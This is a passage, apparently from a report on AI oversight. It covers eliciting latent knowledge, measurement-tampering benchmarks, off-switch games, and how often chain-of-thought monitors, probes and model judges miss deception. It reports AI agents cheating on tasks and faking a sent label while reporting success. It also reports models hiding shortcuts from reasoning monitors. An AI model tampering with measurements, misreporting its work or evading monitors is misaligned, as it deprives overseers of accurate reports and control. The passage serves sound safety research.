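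In its 2025 approach to AI safety, Google DeepMind has a similar aim, called *amplified oversight*, which is that people should be able to judge an AI's output about as well as if they understood all the AI's reasons for it. One proposed method uses a second AI as a critic, which should point out any subtle flaw the first AI hides in its work and explain it to a human judge. The method also breaks questions that are too hard for people into easier ones, though people may have biases about those as well.

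None of this helps with harms the AI doesn't foresee. If the AI doesn't know that an action is unsafe, the formula is true however little the overseer knows. Two chemists who don't know that a compound is toxic can share everything they know and still poison someone. An AI may also not know what it will do later. Christiano's example is an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Before then, the AI may have no plan to misbehave that it could report.

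### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into one about training. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the defences, so an AI operates them.

The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

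1. A trained *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. Another model, trained on people's judgements, scores how good the predicted video looks.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted the video correctly without somehow representing the fake or the tampering, and in that sense it knows something the owner doesn't.

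More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. They don't want to rely on sensors alone, partly because a powerful search program would still be looking for plans that fool the owner. They would rather add a *reporter*, another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

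People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people understand everything that happens and any attempt at tampering is clumsy enough to spot. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owner both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The two nets contain different variables. The predictor's might record what is at every point in space, while the owner's has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

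One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, converts the predictor's picture of the world into the owner's terms, for instance by locating the diamond and checking whether it is inside the vault. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

To illustrate the difference with the cart, suppose the AI can see both the cart's exact position and the overseer's reading, and the overseer trains a reporter to answer "Is the cart safe?" The overseer can label the answer only when it knows whether the cart is safe, which is when the reading is at most 6 or at least 9.

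| Case | Position | Reading | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 | 6 | safe | safe |
| Training | 9 | 10 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Later, with a forged reading | 9 | 3 | unsafe | safe |

The training data come only from cases the overseer could label without a reporter's help. In these cases the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same score, so training doesn't favour the honest one. But if the overseer mislabels a case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

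One objection is that real neural networks don't reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano and colleagues reply that a good training method should still work if one did. They develop their ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible situation where it fails. A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but not how often it would. In 2021 they expected that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

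### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large family of training methods cannot guarantee an honest AI. They describe the AI's situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Some variables are facts about the world, others are the AI's decisions, and one is the reward.

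The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it directly, so the developers cannot base a reward on it. The diagram therefore has arrows from the sunshine to the measurements but none from the sunshine to the reward.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the AI's own best guess. If Y is the variable in question and o is everything the AI observes, the answer y is honest when

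Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible answer ŷ.

Pr_A is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world, which may be wrong. A football referee who follows an assistant's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who wrongly believes the assistants have taken bribes and so overrules a correct call.

Honesty in this sense isn't enough for a belief rule, because the overseer needs the AI's probability as well as its best guess. An AI that sees only a reading of 7 gives the cart a 0.9 chance of being safe. Its honest answer is "safe", but an overseer with a threshold of 0.95 should not signal. Friedl and colleagues note that questions about degrees of belief would need a different definition of honesty.

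Rewarding correct answers encourages honesty during training, since an AI whose goal is to be correct does best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the AI's observations determine the answer and the AI is capable enough, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Honesty is harder to ensure outside training.

Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who marks the AI's answers against a best guess of the right answer. That guess is always right during training, but would be wrong in some situation that training doesn't include. An AI is *robustly capable* on the training situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. A training method is *indifferent* between such AIs if, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. The theorem is that an indifferent method may produce an *evaluation simulator*, an AI that gives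 the answer the evaluator would believe.

The proof compares two goals:

- **Honest goal:** give the answer that is most likely to be true.
- **Simulating goal:** give the answer that the evaluator will mark as correct.

In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers achieve both goals. An AI that pursues the simulating goal everywhere is therefore robustly capable on the training situations, and an indifferent method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this AI repeats the evaluator's mistake, even though its own model of the world contains the right answer.

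The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, because every robustly capable AI is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose the overseer labels every reading of 7 "safe". An AI that sees the cart at position 8 and the reading at 7 is rewarded only if it answers "safe". Random mistakes do less damage because the AI can't predict them and may still do best by being honest.

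### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a dishonest AI is possible, but doesn't show how likely it is. The argument relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods usually favour some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, and the direct translator might be simpler than a detailed simulation of a person. Christiano and colleagues looked at several ways of making training favour the direct translator and argued that each could still fail. Developers don't have to use an indifferent method, but if they rely on one that favours honesty, they need evidence that it does.

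The theorem also covers only feedback on what the AI does. It doesn't cover methods that inspect the AI's internal calculations and reward it for reporting them accurately, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods. The theorem does apply to systems that only answer questions and never act, including designs like Scientist AI.

They assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. A very capable AI might use concepts that match no human variable, and it would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer to a human question. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem harder.

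An overseer with a belief rule doesn't need certainty, so a method that usually produces an honest AI could still be useful. Suppose the overseer gives the reporter a 90 per cent chance of being a direct translator and a 10 per cent chance of being a human simulator. The reading is 3, and because of targeted forgery the cart is unsafe in 9.9 per cent of such cases. The direct translator answers "safe" only if the cart is safe. The human simulator always answers "safe", because that is what an unsuspecting person would conclude from the reading. If the reporter answers "safe", the chance that the cart is unsafe falls to

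(0.1 × 0.099) ÷ (0.901 + 0.1 × 0.099) ≈ 1.1 per cent.

That is good enough for a threshold of 0.95, but a threshold of 0.999 requires the chance that the reporter is a human simulator to be below about 0.9 per cent. Asking the same question again doesn't help, because the same reporter will give the same answer.

### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the SmartVault into an experiment. They built four collections of texts, in which each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the measurements are supposed to track. In a *trusted* part of the data, the measurements always match the truth. In an *untrusted* part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the true answer is no. They call these cases fake positives. A detection method is given the texts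 and the measurements, but never the true answers for the untrusted part.

In the collection closest to the SmartVault, each text is a short computer program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the vault's functions so that they always report a diamond's shine and name. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements stay positive.

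They started with a language model trained to predict the measurements, then tried to find out whether its internal activity also contained the truth. Most of their methods use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on that activity. They train one probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering. They train another to tell untrusted positives from trusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third method erases the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted data. Another method uses no separate probe and leaves out part of the untrusted data when training the language model's overall verdict.

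Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the same kind of score for the earlier step, in which the language model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive.

| Collection | True answer to find | Score for predicting the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
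| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | 0.93 | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories written by GPT-4 | Will the AI in the story make its profit target? | 0.91 | The disagreement probe did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does the text meet a certain condition? | 0.75 | The disagreement and strangeness probes beat the simple methods |
| Function correctness | Does the program work? | 0.80 | The simple methods did better than the new ones |

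The "simple" methods just train the language model further on the measurements. The paper reports the diamond results inconsistently. According to its text, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, four did. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted data scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake positives above real ones.

The disagreement probe works only if tampering sometimes fails, because an AI that always forges every measurement leaves no disagreements to learn from. The tampering in these data was also created by the researchers, not by an AI trying to escape detection. The language models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to what larger models' internal activity would reveal.

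Researchers have since developed other ways to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 method that trains language models to explain this activity in words. In 2026, the experiments they wanted to see still included new benchmarks of this kind and test models with hidden knowledge.

### Telling different causes apart

A detector of fake positives has to distinguish two causes of the same reading. The cart's sensor may show 3 because the cart is near position 3, or because someone set it to 3. Even with full access to a predictor's calculations, the detector may not be able to tell the two causes apart quickly enough to be useful. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this possibility with an example from number theory.

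The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a, multiplies n copies of a together, and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, if n = 6 and a = 2, then 2⁶ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 6 fails. All primes pass, and most other numbers fail after a few choices of a. But a few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

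The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons, just as a camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. If an AI searched for a number that passed the test and had some property that is rare among primes, it might well find a Carmichael number.

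For prime numbers, a better test exists. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. When n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1, so 561 isn't prime. But the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to this better one, and for many years people had only tests with such gaps. A trained network might likewise learn to predict sensor readings without learning anything that separates real readings from forged ones.

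ARC hoped to prove that sufficiently different causes can always be told apart efficiently. The author knew of no clear counterexample, but gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some exact version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Part of the difficulty is that nobody has defined exactly when two causes count as different.

If the claim is false, rewarding honest answers may not work, because training can't produce a reporter that makes a distinction no efficient program can make. Inspecting the network's calculations would fail for the same reason. The AI then arguably doesn't know that the sensor readings are false, so the formula K_AI φ → K_O φ is satisfied while the AI carries out a harmful plan. ARC argues that people should try to prevent this failure whether or not the word "knowledge" applies to it. One fallback is to make the sensors so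 hard to fool that an AI could do so only by deliberately tampering with them, and then to detect the attempt.

### Describing the evaluator to the AI

An evaluation simulator would be useful if it could simulate an evaluator who makes no mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try something like this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Each training example describes the evaluator, for instance how biased or easily swayed they are. After training, the developer gives the AI a description of an ideal evaluator.

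In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer earns the model more than correcting it when s, the evaluator's suggestibility, is above 1, and less when s is below 1. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The researchers then told the model that s was zero, a value it had never seen. It agreed with 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. But these figures are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and in three of those runs the model never learned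 to use the description.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on articles with a strong or moderate political slant, each labelled with its slant, and then asked the model for unbiased articles. It treated both sides even-handedly in 64.8 per cent of cases, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the labels prevented just under half of the drop. The AI that did the scoring belonged to the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected the results.

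In both experiments, a model trained with shuffled labels did no better than one trained without labels, so the benefit came from the labels being accurate. This seriously limits the method for an overseer worried about hidden tampering, who doesn't know which training judgements were mistaken or why. The method also relies on behaviour alone, so the impossibility theorem applies to it if training does not favour one capable AI over another. Several ways of responding to "an evaluator with no suggestibility" may fit the same training data, and some of them may be dishonest.

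### When the AI decides whether to ask

Even an honest AI with the same goals as the overseer may have reason not to ask before it acts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this in a game where an AI and a person each see only part of the situation. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow or block the action. Both receive the same payoff, and both play as well as possible.

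In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for deleting the files is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Version | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
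| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits and can't send any message. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

The person and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is new. When asked, the person still blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, the highest they can get without messages. Running old code on version 2.0 does a little harm, but if the AI asked about old code, the person would block it on version 1.0, where it works.

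If the AI can tell the person which kind of code it has, it can wait every time and the person can allow exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. The person could instead tell the AI the version and let it decide, with the same payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever either side can report everything it sees, the other can make all the decisions.

They also prove that adding possible messages never lowers the best average payoff, since the person and the AI can ignore the extra messages. But extra messages don't always make the AI wait more often. The following game simplifies their example and changes one payoff from 1 to 1.5 to break a tie, because in the original an AI that always waits can do equally well with two messages. The person sees which of four machines is in use, the AI sees which of three programs it has, and all 12 combinations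 are equally likely.

| Machine | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

With no way to tell the programs apart, the AI should always wait, and the person should allow only machine 4. The total over the 12 combinations is 30, an average of 2.5.

Suppose the AI can send one of two messages. It does best by using them to tell the person whether it has program A or program B. The person then allows A on machines 1 and 4 and B on machines 2 and 4, for a total of 15 for each program. No message is left for program C. If the AI waited and sent the message for A, the person would allow C on machines 1 and 4, for a total of 9. Running C without asking gives −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5. So the AI now acts alone whenever it has program C, a third of the time, and the average payoff rises to 39.5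 ÷ 12, or about 3.29.

With three messages, the AI can report exactly which program it has, so the person knows everything the AI knows about the program, as the formula requires. The AI can again wait every time, and the average payoff rises to about 3.46. A channel that carries only part of what the AI knows can leave the person with less control than having no channel.

These results assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that the game is played once, and that the person draws the right conclusions from the AI's decision to wait. If the person ignores what that decision implies, giving them more information about the situation can lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues also warn that a payoff function may leave out some of what the person cares about. In that case, an AI that runs program C without asking may maximise the payoff while denying the person the chance to object.

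## What a learned monitor's silence shows

An overseer whom the AI doesn't consult can still run a learned monitor, a trained model that flags actions, outputs or internal states as suspect. The monitor usually raises no alarm, and the overseer lets the AI carry on. "No alarm" is a fact about the monitor, just as a reading of 6 is a fact about the cart's sensor, so before using it in a belief rule, the overseer has to work out how likely an action is to be unsafe when the monitor is silent.

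### From silence to a probability

The answer depends on three numbers. The base rate b is the share of all actions that are unsafe. The miss rate m is the share of unsafe actions that raise no alarm. The false alarm rate f is the share of safe actions that do raise one. Then

P(unsafe | no alarm) = bm ÷ (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe, and the monitor misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are unsafe, and the monitor misses 50 of them. It is also silent for 979,020 of the 999,000 safe actions. When the monitor is silent, the chance that the action is unsafe is therefore 50 in 979,070, or about 1 in 20,000.

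Now suppose that 1 action in 10 is unsafe and the monitor misses half of those, with the same false alarm rate. Out of a million actions, 50,000 unsafe ones and 882,000 safe ones raise no alarm, so an action that raises no alarm has about a 1 in 19 chance of being unsafe. The overseer's belief that it is safe is about 0.946, just below a threshold of 0.95.

Much of the reassurance in the first case comes from the risk having been only 1 in 1,000 before the monitor ran. Silence multiplies the odds of harm by m ÷ (1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. This is about 1/20 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A crashed monitor is silent whatever the AI does, so m is 1, f is 0 and the odds stay the same. An overseer who halts the AI only on an alarm will let it continue even when the monitor has crashed, so a belief rule also needs evidence that the monitor is running.

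False alarms barely change what silence means, but checking them takes time. In the first case the monitor raises 950 real alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 22 is real. An overseer who gets tired of checking alarms may raise the score that triggers one, which also raises the miss rate.

Base rates vary widely between AIs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of test runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that the tracker's results for 20 models range from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. The last column below shows what silence would mean for a monitor with a 5 per cent miss rate and a 2 per cent false alarm rate.

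| AI model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating after silence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about 1 in 2,400 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | about 1 in 230 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | about 1 in 13 |

The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on all three models and that the overseer's tasks are about as likely to make them misbehave as the test scenarios were.

### Good rankings and bad thresholds

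Researchers usually summarise a monitor's accuracy by its AUROC, the same kind of ranking score as in the tampering benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing. It averages over every alarm level, including levels with too many false alarms to be usable. A monitor that caught nothing at false alarm rates up to 2 per cent and everything at higher rates would still score 0.98.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 477 variants of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, each with some pressure to misreport, such as a broken tool or a used-up quota. They trained a probe on a language model's internal activity to recognise transcripts in which the agent had told the user something false. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the false reports at a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. If 1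 report in 10 is false, a report that the probe doesn't flag at the 1 per cent setting still has about a 1 in 12 chance of being false.

A badly placed threshold can make a monitor's verdicts worthless even when its scores are good. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions did not follow, but the model answered "yes" every time, so as a monitor for bad arguments it would have had a miss rate of 100 per cent.

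Yet the model favoured "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. The gap between its output scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. But the "yes" score was always higher, so the model always answered "yes". Changing only the cut-off, which Villuri and colleagues fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

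The best cut-off depended on the question's wording, and a cut-off fitted to one wording worked less well for others. An overseer who rewrites an AI judge's instructions should therefore measure the judge's miss rate again. Engineers can set the alarm level from labelled examples of unsafe actions. This gives a guarantee like that of the conformal shields, but only if new cases resemble those examples.

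### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer or act. A monitor can read it for signs of a plan to misbehave. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in 2025, found that this can catch far more cheating on programming tasks than reading actions and outputs alone. The monitor can be a weaker model than the one it reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

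A monitor's silence is good evidence of safety only if unsafe actions leave signs in the model's written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two requirements: *legibility*, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. The monitor must also recognise the signs when it reads them. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) separately measures how often a model states what influenced its decision and how reliably a monitor detects misbehaviour.

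A monitor's miss rate depends on how many unsafe plans the text reveals and how many of those the monitor recognises. If the text reveals 80 per cent of unsafe plans and the monitor recognises 90 per cent of those, the monitor catches 72 per cent of unsafe plans and misses 28 per cent. A perfect reader of the same text would still miss 20 per cent. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) stresses that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

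In one test in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), a monitor has to detect that a hint in the question influenced the model's answer. The monitor missed some cases in which two small models gave the hinted answer with written reasoning but not without it. These misses are hard to explain by saying that the model had already settled on the answer and the text only justified it. They give reason to doubt the hope that difficult harmful acts will leave evidence because a model can't do them without reasoning in writing.

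Newer models may also do less of their reasoning in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers believe this of OpenAI's Astra. An overseer therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one model holds for its successor.

A model could instead report its own misbehaviour as it happens. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four reasoning models tools for doing this and tested them on flattery, bias and *reward hacking* (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose). The models never reported high-severity misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the tools, so the absence of a report was no evidence that nothing serious had happened.

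### How training changes what silence means

A monitor's miss rate can also change during training. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. In both cases, a monitor that reads the reasoning raises fewer flags.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

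In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from one small comparison. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose a monitor catches every shortcut that the reasoning mentions and no others, and has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that the model takes a shortcut in 10 per cent of tasks at the start and, after the 26 per cent increase, in 12.6 per cent at the end.

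| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a shortcut | 10% | 12.6% |
| Miss rate | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Tasks that raise an alarm | 10.7% | 9.8% |
| Chance of a shortcut after silence | 1 in 80 | 1 in 20 |

The monitor raises fewer alarms at the end of training even though the model takes more shortcuts. An overseer who assumed the miss rate hadn't changed would conclude from the alarms that shortcuts had fallen to about 8.9 per cent. As with the human simulator, training has rewarded what looks right to the evaluator.

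*CoT Monitoring* reports that including a monitor of the agents' reasoning in the reward can make them more capable and better aligned when the training pressure is low. But after any such training, the overseer needs a new estimate of the miss rate, based on evidence that the penalty didn't affect. For example, Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it also examined the solutions.

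### Outputs judged by another model

Another language model can judge what an AI does and reports. How much the judge sees makes a large difference. In one task, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend. The forwarding failed because the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the failure. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

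A judge that saw only the final report would probably have raised no alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their judge the record of the agent's actions and their results, and had it check each claim against what the agent had already observed. This also let the judge separate false reports from honest reports of failure.

Judges can do badly even with the full record. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge the conduct of agents built on seven language models. On one benchmark, its verdicts matched the reference labels in only about 53 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. These figures combine misses with false alarms, so they don't show how likely an action is to be safe when the judge raises no alarm. If 1 action in 10 is unsafe, a judge that never raises an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it misses every unsafe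 action.

The reference labels in this test came from a majority vote of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5. If the judge and at least two of those models overlook the same unsafe action, the judge's silence is scored as correct. The measured miss rate may therefore be too low.

Zhou and colleagues' method gives the language model smaller questions. Suppose a user wants a hotel booking to start on the day their flight arrives. The flight arrives on 16 March, but the agent has booked the hotel from 15 March. A judge reading the whole record may overlook the one-day difference. In their method, a program or a language model extracts the two dates, and a logic solver checks them against the rule. The method scored 16.6 per cent better than the plain judges on average. But it can still fail to flag a violation if the solver receives wrong facts or if the language model has written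 the rules incorrectly.

### Probes

A monitor that reads text can't distinguish an honest statement from an identical lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether a probe can. They used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, but one had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At an alarm threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the true denials. If 1 denial in 10 were a lie, the probe's silence would leave a chance of about 1 in 150 that a given denial was a lie.

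They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on which model is being studied. They also tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

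On one set of these tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The margins are small, but probes take far less compute to run. The text monitors were not given the agents' reasoning, and the main comparison left out some commercial models because they blocked too many requests. The probes detect only statements that the model believes to be false, so a probe's silence doesn't rule out a true but misleading answer.

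A probe may add little to what the overseer could learn from the outputs. In the logic test, Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". For models about seven and thirteen times as large, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.010 and 0.008. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial and concerned correct answers rather than lies. The visible text also can't help in a case like the two identical denials.

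### How much access, and to what kind of lie

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an outside auditor needs to detect lies. They trained probes on four language models that had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They varied the number of transcripts, the size of the probe and how many of the model's internal layers it could read. These are average results on new examples of the same type of lie:

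| Transcripts for training | Access to internal layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One layer | 0.98 |

The layer nearest the output provided almost all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Larger probes helped only a little. These results are averages, and the models differed. With the reply text alone, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. For Mistral, more data could make up for having no access to the layers.

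The probes did much worse on types of lie that were not in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one type of lie it was 0.49 on one model and 0.47 on another, which is no better than guessing. When a monitor at that level raises no alarm, the overseer learns essentially nothing, however well the monitor did on familiar lies.

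Adding more data of the original type slightly lowered AUROC on new types, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, at the levels of access that included internal layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, which may be absent when a model lies for another reason.

There are two broad responses. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and argues for matching each probe to a narrow type of deception. On one dataset this raised AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained general probes on many types at once, and found that more data made them better at detecting hidden side tasks. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' result, because Goyal's team added examples of a single type, while Hollinsworth's team drew theirs from all 28 sources. Neither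 approach gives the overseer a miss rate for untested types of deception.

### Several monitors

If each of two monitors misses 5 per cent of unsafe actions and their misses are independent, both miss the same action only 0.25 per cent of the time. But monitors often fail on the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

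effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.128, or about 2.18. However many similar judges join the panel, it can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise shows that adding judges can't increase the independent evidence without limit if their errors remain equally and positively correlated.

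The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but nobody could tell from the votes alone which model to trust.

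Suppose the misses of two safety monitors are as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's judges. The chance that both miss an unsafe action is then

0.05² + 0.391 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

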